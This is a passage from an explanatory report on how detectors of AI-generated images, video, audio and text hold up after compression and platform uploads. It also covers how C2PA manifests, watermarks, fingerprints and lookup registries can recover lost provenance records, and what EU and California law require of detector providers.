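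Suppose a generator's last step doubles a picture's width from 512 to 1,024 pixels, so that pixels 1 and 2 resemble each other slightly more than pixels 2 and 3. A detector called NPR measures such differences within 2-by-2-pixel squares. If a platform shrinks the picture to 720 pixels across, each new pixel blends about 1.4 old ones, and the pairs no longer line up with the detector's squares. JPEG's rounding then removes much of the remaining pattern because the differences are faint and fine-grained.

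Ordinary handling can also put similar traces into real photographs. Software that enlarges a photo computes new pixels from their neighbours, much as a generator does. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) tested six published detectors in *BIAS-ID* and found that three tended to give enlarged images a higher AI score. JPEG can also cause confusion because, according to Grommelt and colleagues, diffusion models trained on JPEG images reproduce patterns that look like JPEG damage.

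Some detectors examine noise, meaning what remains after subtracting a smoothed version of the picture. Camera sensors and AI generators leave different noise. Compression changes this noise. A phone's noise reduction also removes some of it before the photo is saved, which could make a genuine photo look more like an AI image.

Video detectors can also check for inconsistencies between frames, such as flickering textures. Video compression can smooth out small flickers by copying blocks between frames, and it can introduce jumps at the frames it stores in full. In synthetic speech, the usual trace comes from the vocoder, which turns a coarse description of the sound into a waveform. A phone line removes any high-frequency part of that trace.

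### When a detector learns the file format

If all the real images in a detector's training data are JPEG files and all the AI-generated ones are PNG files, the detector can score well in training just by recognising JPEG compression. GenImage, a large public dataset that many researchers use, has this imbalance.

To measure the effect, Grommelt and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network on GenImage, then compressed the AI images in the test set. Even at JPEG quality 95, which causes very little visible damage, the detector classified many more of them as real. This alone didn't prove that the detector had learned the file format, since compression might have destroyed traces of AI generation.

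The researchers therefore tested the detector on real portraits saved without compression, and it wrongly flagged 20% of them as AI. When they compressed the same portraits at quality 95, the false alarm rate fell to 5%, and at quality 60 it fell to zero. Real photos have no traces of generation to lose, so the detector must have been treating compression itself as a sign of a real photo.

The researchers then retrained the detector with equal formats, keeping only the real photos that were at quality 96 and compressing the AI images to match. The table shows average accuracy across GenImage's generators. Guessing would give 50%.

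| JPEG quality of the test images | Trained on the original files | Trained on equal formats |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 54% | 67% |
| 80 | 51% | 59% |
| 60 | 51% | 55% |

Equalising the formats helped at every compression quality, but the retrained detector was still close to guessing at quality 60, probably because that much compression does remove the traces. Image size was another shortcut, since each generator in the dataset produces images of one fixed size. When the researchers equalised both format and size for three of the generators, average accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

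The same shortcut can cause false alarms if the imbalance is reversed. Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors on the same 800 real and 800 AI images, varying only the compression. The detectors give each image a score from 0 (real) to 1 (AI). The table shows how much JPEG compression changed the average score.

| Training images | Change for real photos | Change for AI images |
|---|---|---|
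| Random compression of both kinds | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only the real photos compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only the AI images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

A detector from the second row would miss AI images after an upload, and one from the third row would label real photos as AI-generated. It is hard to distinguish the two with an ordinary robustness test, which compresses all the test images equally and reports only the overall accuracy. AIDE, a published detector, became more accurate in such a test as compression increased, while its scores for both real and AI images shifted towards "real".

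Test sets can have the same flaw as training sets. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes one in which a program could separate the real images from the AI ones by the JPEG header alone. One detector had a nearly perfect score on this set, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of that score came from traces of AI. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy JPEG compression seemed to make one method work better because the real images were JPEGs and the fakes were PNGs. Correcting the formats changed that trend.

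### Images after one upload

For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 20,000 real photos and 40,000 AI images from eight generators to Facebook, X and Telegram, then downloaded them. Facebook degraded the images most, shrinking wide ones to 720 pixels across and compressing them at JPEG qualities from 61 to 92. X used a quality of 87 and Telegram used 85.

The researchers trained six detectors on images that had not been through any platform, and they do not mention setting a new threshold for the shared images, which could have made the results look better. The table gives averages for five of the detectors, calculated from the published results for each generator and photo collection.

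| Detector | AI images flagged, original | AI images flagged, after Facebook | Real photos flagged, original | Real photos flagged, after Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 60% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| P2G | 91% | 54% | Under 1% | 0% |
| R50-ND | 79% | 81% | 0% | 8% |
| CLIP-D | 93% | 88% | 3% | 11% |
| MISLNet | 61% | 76% | 2% | 58% |

NPR and P2G fail by missing fakes. Users would see few false alarms and might trust the tools, although a "real" result for a Facebook picture means very little. MISLNet seems to catch more AI images after the upload, but it also flags 58% of real photos, so it has lost most of its ability to distinguish the two.

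X served as a control because it leaves images of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged, and two of the eight generators make images that small. NPR detected 43% and 41% of their images before upload, and 43% and 42% after upload to X. On Facebook it detected only 8% and 11%, so Facebook's processing must have caused the losses.

CLIP-D did best overall. It uses CLIP, a general vision model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, and its own training included JPEG compression. P2G also uses CLIP but was trained without compressed images, which the researchers think explains its losses. Training on compressed images evidently isn't enough by itself, because MISLNet's training also included them and it still did worse than CLIP-D.

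Even CLIP-D would be hard to use for screening a whole platform. If 10,000 of a million Facebook images were AI-generated, it would correctly flag about 8,800 of them and wrongly flag about 109,000 real photos. After the Facebook upload, CLIP-D wrongly flagged 21% of real portraits from the photo site Flickr, but only 1% of the real photos in the other collection.

That other collection includes pictures enhanced by phones and cameras, some with AI. Before these photos were shared, the detectors wrongly flagged at most 3% of them. But the detectors had trained on photos from the same collection, so they might do worse on a new phone with different processing. The study also didn't include real photos compressed by a neural network, such as JPEG AI files.

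### Images after several apps or a new photograph

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a harsher test, RRDataset, in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI images two to six times each through a set of eight messaging apps and social platforms, including WhatsApp, WeChat and Instagram. They also re-captured every image by printing and scanning it, or by photographing a print, a screen or a projection.

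They tested 17 detectors after training them further on part of the dataset. Sharing made 14 of them miss more AI images, and re-capture made 16 miss more. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) later ran the same test on newer general vision models in *Simplicity Prevails*. They added only a simple classifier to each model and trained it on GenImage, without RRDataset images. The table shows both studies' results, with the newer models in the last two rows.

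| Detector | AI flagged, original | AI flagged, shared | AI flagged, re-captured | Real flagged, original | Real flagged, shared | Real flagged, re-captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| DRCT-ConvB | 94% | 93% | 64% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| DINOv3 | 93% | 71% | 65% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
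| SigLIP2 | 93% | 70% | 56% | 13% | 51% | 12% |

SAFE had the highest detection rate of all 17 detectors on the original images and the lowest after sharing, so a detector's score on original images is a poor predictor of its performance on social media. DIRE passes each image through a diffusion model and measures how well the model can reconstruct it. Sharing hardly affected this method, but it failed on re-captured images. AIDE was the most stable, but it flagged about a fifth of real photos as AI-generated in every condition.

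DRCT-ConvB's results after sharing are very good, but its extra training on RRDataset may have helped. DINOv3's figures are probably closer to what a checker would get with unfamiliar pictures. DINOv3 missed 29% of AI images after sharing, compared with 7% before, while its false alarms fell slightly. A lower threshold for shared images might recover some of the misses, but neither study describes trying one.

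Zhou and colleagues argue that recent vision models are good at detecting AI images because the web pictures they were trained on already included many of them. To test this, they compared two versions of DINOv3 on AI images from online communities. The version trained on web pictures detected 90% of the images, while the version trained only on satellite photos detected 12%. This supports their explanation, although satellite photos differ from web pictures in many other ways.

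Sharing also makes it harder for people to recognise AI images. Li and colleagues showed participants realistic scenes of war, disasters and other news subjects. The participants recognised 46% of the original AI images and 23% of the shared ones. The drop was smaller after they had studied a few examples.

### Deepfakes collected from the web

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected media that people had found online and suspected of being AI-generated, and established which items were real. The collection includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It shows how detectors perform when compression, generators, subjects and languages all differ from those in earlier tests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

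Nine open-source detectors did little better than guessing. The best one scored a fake item higher than a real one only 63% of the time. On the older test sets for which their developers had published results, all nine had reached at least 87%.

Commercial detectors were much better. The best ones correctly classified about 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings. The best image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and its published scores imply a false positive rate of about 1%, so a positive result was fairly strong evidence that an image was fake. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake. These products date from December 2024, and both detectors and generators have changed a great deal since.

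Additional training on part of the collection brought the best open-source video and audio detectors close to the commercial ones, at 75% and 86% respectively. Everyday edits still caused errors. Text overlaid on images lowered accuracy by 9%, and background music made the audio detectors miss considerably more fakes.

### Nvidia's claim about re-encoded video

Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, which appeared in summer 2026, is meant for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. It scores each frame and then estimates the probability that the whole video is synthetic, and it isn't limited to particular generators.

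The EBU's mixed results with the demonstration version neither confirm nor refute Nvidia's claim that its signals are resilient to compression and re-encoding. The EBU doesn't say how many clips it tried, and it doesn't compare the same clips before and after re-encoding, so unfamiliar generators rather than compression could have caused the poor results.

The image tests show that the claim is plausible but not certain. R50-ND and NPR both rely on fine traces. R50-ND kept its detection rate after Facebook's processing because its training included heavy compression and other distortions, but NPR failed almost completely. Video compression is usually much harsher than JPEG. Testing the claim would require running real and AI-generated clips through several platforms, applying one fixed threshold to every version, and reporting missed fakes and false alarms separately.

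### Cloned voices after codecs

ASVspoof, a series of research competitions, is the main public test for cloned voices. For the latest edition, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the organisers put genuine and fake speech through 11 codec conditions and left some recordings uncompressed. Four of the conditions reduce the sound to telephone quality.

Researchers usually report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. When they calculate it separately for each codec, they are in effect tuning the threshold to each codec. As with watermarks, this can make a detector look more robust than it would be for a bank or newsroom that uses one fixed threshold.

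In 2024, codecs still made a large difference to the detection of faked speech. One competition entry, *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), had an equal error rate of 1.2% on uncompressed speech but did much worse on two conditions: MP3 followed by the neural codec EnCodec, and Speex at telephone quality. A newer system, in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), varies much less across codecs. Its equal error rate was between 2.9% and 3.5% in ten codec conditions and 4.5% in the remaining one. The rate depended more on how the voice was faked, ranging from 0.5% to 7.7% across methods.

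Compression can also make genuine speech look fake. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports a detector that caught nearly all the fakes in ASVspoof 5 but did poorly on genuine recordings, which the researchers attribute to compression. Adding EnCodec compression to the training data made little difference, but adding noise, room echoes and other distortions brought the equal error rate below the 5.6% of the competition's best single system.

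Neural codecs cause a more basic problem, because they rebuild speech with networks much like those in voice generators. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) trained detectors to recognise fake speech made with such codecs. One detector's equal error rate rose from 10.7% against ordinary genuine recordings to 22.1% when those recordings had been through neural codecs. The better a detector recognises a codec's traces, the more likely it is to flag genuine speech from a calling app that uses that codec.

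### AI-written text

Text detectors examine word statistics. GPTZero, for example, uses a language model to measure how predictable each word is and how much that predictability varies through the text. AI-written text tends to be more predictable. Other detectors, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of all three detectors on clean passages of about 500 words. It removed titles and headings so that they couldn't rely on formatting. The table shows how often the detectors were wrong.

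| Detector | Human text flagged as AI | AI text missed, simple prompt | AI text missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

These results are very good for ordinary AI text, far better than those of most image detectors. The zero false positive rates come from 495 human passages, so even if the passages were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Originality.ai's errors were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 10% of human passages. Imitation was hardest to detect in scientific writing, where the detectors missed 24% to 29% of it.

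Copying and pasting leaves word statistics intact. Epoch AI did not test transcripts, scanned pages or edited text, but a rough calculation suggests that scanning errors could cause a detector that relies on perplexity to mistake AI text for human writing. Perplexity, the usual measure of surprise, is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model is choosing from. Suppose a 100-token AI text has a perplexity of 8, and scanning software garbles five tokens so badly that the model gives each a probability of one in a million. The perplexity rises to about 14, even if the other 95 tokens stay just as predictable.

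If a transcription service uses a language model to smooth out an interview, the model replaces some of the speaker's odd phrasing with more predictable words, and a detector might flag the result as AI. Whether that is a false alarm depends on how much the model rewrote. Pangram and GPTZero can return a "Mixed" verdict for such cases, but Epoch AI's test used only passages that were entirely human or entirely AI, so it didn't measure how well that verdict works.

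## Recovering a lost record from a watermark, fingerprint or log

If a platform drops a picture's manifest, a checker can still recover the record, provided the AI company kept a copy and something in the picture links to it. C2PA calls this kind of link a soft binding. It can be a watermark that carries an identifying number, or a fingerprint computed from the picture. The hash in a manifest matches only one exact file, but a soft binding should also match the smaller, more compressed copies that platforms serve.

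### One lookup from start to finish

Suppose an AI company wants its records to survive social media. Following C2PA's guidance for developers, its software can prepare each picture in four steps:

1. It adds a watermark whose payload is a number unique to that picture. This has to happen before signing.
2. It writes the same number into the manifest, with the name of the watermarking method.
3. It signs the manifest and embeds it in the file.
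4. It stores a copy of the manifest in an online database, called a manifest repository, where the number serves as the search key.

A user then posts the picture, the platform compresses it into a new file without the manifest, and a journalist downloads that copy. Her software first has to read the number. The file doesn't show whose watermark it might contain, so the software may need to try several detectors. Without error correction, the software also needs every bit of the payload to be intact. In the PixelSeal test described earlier, fewer than a third of pictures kept every bit after one JPEG compression.

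A misread number usually matches no record, but it can match another picture's. A 32-bit payload allows about 4.3 billion numbers. If a company has given 43 million pictures random numbers, a random wrong number has a 1% chance of belonging to another picture. If the company numbered them consecutively, an error in any of the last 20 bits would almost always produce another picture's number.

Next, the software has to find the right repository. C2PA's lookup specification defines a standard web request. The software sends the number, along with the name of the watermarking method, and the repository returns the identifiers of any matching manifests, which the software can download. The specification also describes a directory service that records which repository holds the manifest for a given watermark. Without this directory, the software has to query every repository it knows.

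The repository must be online, accept the journalist's request and still hold the manifest. C2PA's design makes storage voluntary, and the guidance recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove their records, or decide which ones the public can search. This protects privacy, but a lookup may then find no manifest even when the watermark is readable.

Finally, the software validates the manifest, and old records can fail here. Under C2PA's technical specification, a manifest without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. The specification also distinguishes a valid manifest from a valid asset, a file whose signed parts nobody has changed. The journalist's copy is not a valid asset, because the platform's compression changed it and the hash no longer matches. She has a genuine record of a picture that hers appears to derive from, but she still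 has to establish that the two show the same thing.

If the manifest stores a fingerprint of the original picture, software can compare it with the fingerprint of the user's copy. A mismatch means that somebody altered the picture or that the number used to look up the manifest led to the wrong one.

The lookup depends on reading the number, finding the repository, getting access, validating the manifest and matching it to the picture. If each of these five steps independently worked 95% of the time, the lookup would succeed only 77% of the time.

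Recovery is easier inside one organisation. C2PA gives the example of a news company whose older production software drops manifests. The company watermarks incoming material and stores the manifests in its own repository. At the end of production, it reads the watermark to find the old manifest and includes it in a new one. The company knows which detector to use and which repository to search, and it can test the watermark on its own software.

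### Registries that exist today

C2PA's official list of soft-binding methods had 57 entries in November 2026, 48 of them watermarks and nine fingerprints. Only nine of the 57 entries give an address for lookups, and they belong to six services: Trufo, AIWatermark, DeepMark, BlockFact, Monolith and AIDR Studio.

Not all six would help the journalist. DeepMark describes its service as a demo that signs manifests with test certificates, so a validator would not trust those manifests. Monolith uses SHA-256, an exact hash, which no longer matches after any recompression. BlockFact's watermark carries a 32-bit key derived from another hash. If such keys are effectively random, then once the service has registered about 77,000 files, there is a 50% chance that at least two share a key, and the service would need another way to tell them apart. An address on the list also doesn't show how many records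 a service holds.

Adobe also runs a lookup service, although its entries on the list give no address. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* explains how to use the service for pictures with a TrustMark watermark, which is Adobe's own. The checker's software reads the number in the watermark and sends it to Adobe with the picture. Adobe returns the identifier and location of any matching manifest, and the software downloads the manifest. The example request needs an access key. A newsroom with unpublished material may hesitate to send the picture to another company.

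C2PA's list includes Microsoft's InvisMark without a lookup address and doesn't include SynthID. Someone who finds a SynthID watermark in a ChatGPT picture can learn that the picture is AI-generated, but can't use the list to find its lost manifest. Several smaller companies say their watermarks lead to stored manifests but list no public address, so outsiders may have to contact each company.

### Fingerprints and the size of the database

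Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged. A simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest, which gives a 64-bit code. Compression hardly changes the average brightness of the area each square covers, so only a few bits flip, in squares close to average brightness. To find a match, a database search returns stored codes that differ from the new one in at most a few bits.

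Allowing more bits to differ finds more damaged copies but also produces more false matches. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random, about three pairs in 10 billion would differ in at most 8 of 64 bits. The table shows how many false matches to expect from a single search.

| Differences allowed | 1 million pictures stored | 1 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | Practically none | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
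| 8 bits | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 28 |
| 12 bits | 0.2 | 230 | 23,000 |

The last column shows a realistic size for a company as large as Google. At that scale, a setting that works almost perfectly for a small photo archive would give a checker 28 wrong pictures to look through.

Longer codes greatly reduce this problem. With 256 bits and the same proportion of differences (32 bits), chance matches would practically never occur even among 100 billion random codes. But real pictures aren't random. Thousands of people photograph the same landmark from the same spot, and portraits against a plain background have much the same pattern of light and dark. A small edit, such as changing a number on a sign, can also change a picture's meaning without changing its code. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any record found by fingerprint alone.

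Young and colleagues consider fingerprints very good at handling format conversion and modest reductions in size or quality. Fingerprints work much less well when only part of the image is the same, as when a screenshot includes a long caption or someone pastes the image into a collage.

At 8 bytes each, 100 billion codes fit into 800 gigabytes. But a reviewer also needs images to look at, and a 10-kilobyte thumbnail of every picture would take 1,000 terabytes. Video needs codes for many frames and for the soundtrack. Young and colleagues also warn that a company may be unable to move its database to a better fingerprint method, because it would have to compute new codes from the original files, which it may no longer have.

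### Logs of AI-written text

A company can store its chatbot's answers and search them when someone submits a suspicious text. Unlike a watermark, this works even when the answer could be worded only one way.

The search has to tolerate small changes. C2PA's list includes a text fingerprint from WritersLogic that treats a text as the set of its five-word runs. It ignores capitals, punctuation and spacing, so automatic corrections to these, which can weaken a watermark, don't affect the match. Two texts match if the runs they share make up at least 70% of all the different runs across the two texts.

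A 200-word text has 196 five-word runs, and changing one word usually replaces five of them. After six scattered changes, the two versions share 166 of 226 runs, or 73%. After seven, they share 161 of 231, just under the limit. A 100-word excerpt from a 1,000-word answer shares only about 10%, so a company also has to store codes for short passages. Another WritersLogic fingerprint does this with overlapping windows of 512 characters. WritersLogic says neither method survives paraphrasing.

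A search by meaning can do better. It converts each stored answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Krishna and colleagues, who showed that paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, tested this approach in 2023 with a database of 15 million generated texts. The search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs at a false positive rate of 1%. Large chatbots produce far more text. One that writes a billion answers a day would fill such a database in about 22 minutes, and a larger database has more texts that could match by accident.

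A large company can afford to store its AI's answers. If an average answer takes 2 kilobytes, a billion answers a day add up to 730 terabytes a year. Making them searchable by meaning could triple this, since each answer would also need a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a list of 1,000 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle. A complete log includes answers about people's illnesses, legal disputes and relationships. Keeping only the codes would limit the damage from a leak, but anybody with access to the search could still test whether a particular letter came from the chatbot. Anyone checking a text also has to show it to the company. Deleting old entries, as the EU's Code of Practice requires, reduces these risks, but a search then can't find the deleted answers, even if the text is unchanged.

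Logs can also lead to false accusations. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the commas in her essay, the log will hold her essay almost word for word, and a teacher's search would find it. The company could recognise such cases by storing her request with the answer, but it would be keeping even more private material. Short stock phrases also produce misleading matches, because many people write "Thank you for your message" without any help.

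### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude when a company uses a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed the company creates and signs the content on its own secure servers, and that both the watermark and the fingerprint lead to a stored copy of the manifest. They listed 60 combinations of results, such as when the manifest is missing, the watermark is readable and the fingerprint service doesn't respond. Twenty of these give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed.

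| Manifest in the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Present, hash doesn't match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

In the 16 combinations of the first row, the embedded manifest is enough, regardless of the watermark and fingerprint results. The other four combinations use the watermark, which must lead to a stored manifest containing a hash that matches the file being checked.

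The watermark route is therefore much less useful for social media than it seems. It can authenticate a file if a program removed the manifest but left everything the hash covers unchanged. If a platform has compressed or resized the picture, the hash doesn't match, and the study gives the result low confidence even when both the watermark and the fingerprint lead to the right record.

Fingerprints never qualify on their own, because they find similar content and unrelated files can have the same fingerprint. In eight combinations, a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, but the study still classifies this as a "possible match" that needs human review. That seems too strict, because a matching cryptographic hash identifies an exact copy however the checker found the manifest. This objection doesn't apply to recompressed files, because their hashes don't match.

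The study analyzes possible cases and does not measure survival rates. Some combinations are far more common than others, so 20 out of 60 doesn't mean that a third of files can be authenticated. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable signal until more companies adopt C2PA.

They recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies give forensic investigators access to the rest. If tools followed this advice strictly, the public would see almost no recovered records for pictures from social media. But C2PA's own examples show such records to the public. In one, a browser finds the watermark in a screenshot on social media, retrieves the manifest and shows the user that the picture is AI-generated.

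Hiding uncertain matches prevents some false claims, but it also withholds useful information. Suppose somebody uses an AI tool to remove a passer-by from a real photo. A detector that reads only the watermark may report that the picture is AI-generated or AI-edited. The recovered manifest could show which area the AI tool changed, and perhaps a thumbnail of the original. A verification tool could display the manifest with a warning that the copy has changed since signing.

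### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A file can also have a valid manifest and a readable watermark that point to different origins. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced such files on purpose in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, watermarked them with Pixel Seal, and then signed them with a manifest that recorded an edit in a photo editor and didn't mention AI.

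The public Content Credentials checker displayed the researchers' picture as human-edited. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves. When they signed the same picture with an accurate manifest, the checker identified it as AI-generated. The checker doesn't look for watermarks, so its result depended entirely on the metadata.

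The researchers also tested whether the watermark still contradicted the manifest after ordinary handling. They altered the pictures before signing them and counted the watermark as detected if at least 75% of its 256 bits were correct.

| Handling before signing | Lowest bit accuracy | Wrong bits in the worst picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 7 |
| JPEG at quality 80 | 97.3% | 7 |
| 10% centre crop, enlarged to the original size | 90.2% | 25 |
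| Simulated screenshot | 90.6% | 24 |

To simulate a screenshot, the test shrank each picture to 75%, compressed it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarged it again. The detector found the watermark in all 500 pictures under every condition. However, without error correction, the worst picture in each condition, including the one with no alterations, could not have been used to recover a record.

These were fairly mild changes, and the test covered only one watermark. The result also depended on the researchers signing the pictures last, which made the manifests match the altered files. If the pictures had been altered after signing, normally only the watermark would have survived, and there would have been no manifest for it to contradict.

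Nemecek and colleagues propose that checkers read both the watermark and the manifest, and flag any file whose watermark indicates AI when its manifest doesn't. Their version classified all 3,500 test files correctly, though these were variants of the same 500 pictures. The rule is simple, but checkers also need access to the right watermark detector, which is harder in practice.

The researchers call such a file an "authenticated fake", but someone can also create one without meaning to deceive. For example, a person might download an AI picture that has already lost its manifest, brighten it in a C2PA-enabled editor and export it. C2PA's guidance requires the editor to record that it opened an existing picture, but the editor may be unable to determine where that picture came from. The new manifest then describes the edit accurately but omits the picture's AI origin, which the watermark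 still correctly indicates.

The disagreement therefore doesn't show that anyone lied or that either signal is wrong. If the watermark carries an identifying number, the checker can look up the original manifest and compare it with the one in the file. An earlier timestamp on the AI company's record would support the explanation that the picture began as AI output and somebody edited it later. If the checker can detect only that the watermark is present, they learn that AI was involved at some point but have no second record to compare.

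## What it means when a check finds nothing

Most provenance checks will find nothing until far more content carries readable marks. This result has at least five possible causes, and the tools seldom show which one applies. A hurried reader may mistake it for proof that a photo is real.

| Cause | Does the tool reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody used AI to make the content | Only if a manifest from a camera or editor records its origin |
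| The generator adds no mark | No |
| Only another company's detector reads the mark | No, though the tool's maker normally lists the companies it covers |
| Handling destroyed the mark | For a watermark, no; for a manifest, only if a damaged one remains |
| The tool made a mistake | No, though a second check may give a different answer |

OpenAI publishes the most complete explanation of a negative result. Its verification tool may find nothing because the file is older than the marking system, comes from an unsupported product, or has lost its metadata. Compression or cropping may also have degraded the watermark, or an audio clip may be too short. This is general advice on a help page, so it doesn't tell users which cause applies to their file.

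A damaged manifest is more informative than a missing one. Gemini also reads Content Credentials, and Google lists three common reasons they may show as invalid: somebody changed the file without updating the manifest, the manifest's version or the product that wrote it is unsupported, or the manifest is malformed. Gemini doesn't fetch manifests stored online, so it can miss one that another tool would recover.

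### What a negative result does to the odds

Suppose a checker thinks an image is as likely to be AI-made as not, and uses a detector that never gives false positives. Suppose also that 30% of AI images carry the mark this detector reads, and that 90% of those marks survive handling. These numbers are illustrative.

Of 2,000 such images, 1,000 are AI-made, and 300 of those start with the mark. When the images are checked, 270 still have it. The detector finds nothing in the other 730 AI images or in the 1,000 real ones. AI images therefore account for 730 of the 1,730 negative results, so a negative result lowers the probability that an image is AI-made only from 50% to 42%.

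The general formula is:

*P(AI | nothing found) = p(1 − cs) / (p(1 − cs) + 1 − p)*

Here *p* is the probability before the check, *c* is the share of AI images that carry the mark, and *s* is the share of marks that survive. *p* is 50% throughout the table.

| AI images with this mark | Marks that survive | Probability of AI after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 42% |
| 30% | 100% | 41% |
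| 60% | 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 45% | 35% |

Making a watermark more durable hardly helps when few AI images carry it. If 30% of AI images had a watermark that always survived, finding no watermark would only lower the probability that an image is AI-generated to 41%. Durability matters much more once nearly every generator adds a watermark. A survival rate of 45%, which Reuters found for Meta's watermark after heavy cropping, then raises that probability from 9% to 35%.

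The probability that a picture is AI-generated after a negative result also depends on the starting estimate. If 30% of AI-generated pictures carry a signal and 90% of those signals survive, a negative result lowers a 10% estimate to 7.5% and a 90% estimate to 87%. A checker who already has good reason to doubt a picture should still doubt it afterwards.

A missing manifest on a reposted picture is even weaker evidence. If every AI image started with a manifest but platforms dropped 98% of them, finding none would lower the probability that the picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 49.5%.

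A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the false positive rate is 0.1% and the other numbers are the same as in the first row, finding the watermark would raise the probability from 50% to 99.6%.

### Which generators and detectors a check covers

Nobody knows what share of AI images in circulation carries any particular mark. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2026), in *Missing the Mark*, found adequate watermarking in 38% of the image generators they studied. That figure is a share of generators rather than images, so the share of marked images could be much higher if the most popular tools mark theirs. It could be lower among the images that fact-checkers see, because people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark.

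A mark also helps only if the checker has the right detector. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site recognises marked images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. For video and audio, the site shows which segments contain a watermark it detected. Google limits daily use and bans bulk checking by software, so the site can't screen a large collection.

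The new site removes one source of false reassurance. According to Google's help page, Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, so it would return a negative result for a ChatGPT picture with an intact SynthID watermark. The new site can recognise that picture, but neither tool covers Meta's Content Seal or the many other marks that companies use.

The August 2026 census of detectors by Indicator and WITNESS, mentioned earlier, covered 13 companies with enough traffic to come under California's law:

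- the large companies Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok, which has generative features of its own

Seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that caught all the images from its own tool. The other five detectors each missed at least one image, though the result doesn't show how often they failed. A negative answer can therefore be wrong even when someone uses the right company's detector.

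### The duty to offer a detector

The EU's AI Act requires AI output to be detectable but doesn't specify how people should be able to check it. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code of Practice, companies that sign the code must offer a free way to check for each kind of mark they use, and open it to the general public if the public may see the content. They can provide an online service, software that people run themselves, or a public specification from which others can build a detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users when running the detector is expensive. Regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access without volume limits.

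Two less prominent clauses make negative results more reliable over time. The first requires that if a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. Otherwise, a change of watermark could make years of marked content test negative. The second lets users request a digitally signed copy of a result, with a hash of the file, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. Two people who get different answers can then confirm whether they checked the same file with the same tool.

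The interoperability rules, which take effect in February 2027, should reduce negatives caused by using the wrong company's detector. One option in the Code is a "signpost", a publicly readable signal in the content that indicates which detector to use. The signpost also has to survive handling, because if compression destroys it but leaves the main watermark readable, the checker may never learn which detector to try.

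California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The original duty, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, requires companies to offer a free, publicly accessible tool that lets people assess whether the company's own system made or altered an image, video or recording. The duty does not cover text. The tool must show any information it finds in the file about the generating system but withhold personal data. TechInformed adds that the tool must accept a file or web address, and that the duty covers companies with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation.

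Because the EU's grace period ran until 2 December, the missing detectors were a problem mainly under California's law in August.

The state has since amended the Act with SB 1000, which became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters (2026). As of August, the bill removed the size threshold and let companies rely on compliant third-party tools. The bill also renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", according to a California Assembly analysis. The new name is more accurate because the tool checks for a company's disclosure and can't determine whether AI made a file that has none.

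### When Gemini gave contradictory answers

Until the SynthID website opened to everyone, Google directed most people to Gemini for these checks. A chatbot adds another possible source of error, because it has to run the detector on the right file and report the result correctly.

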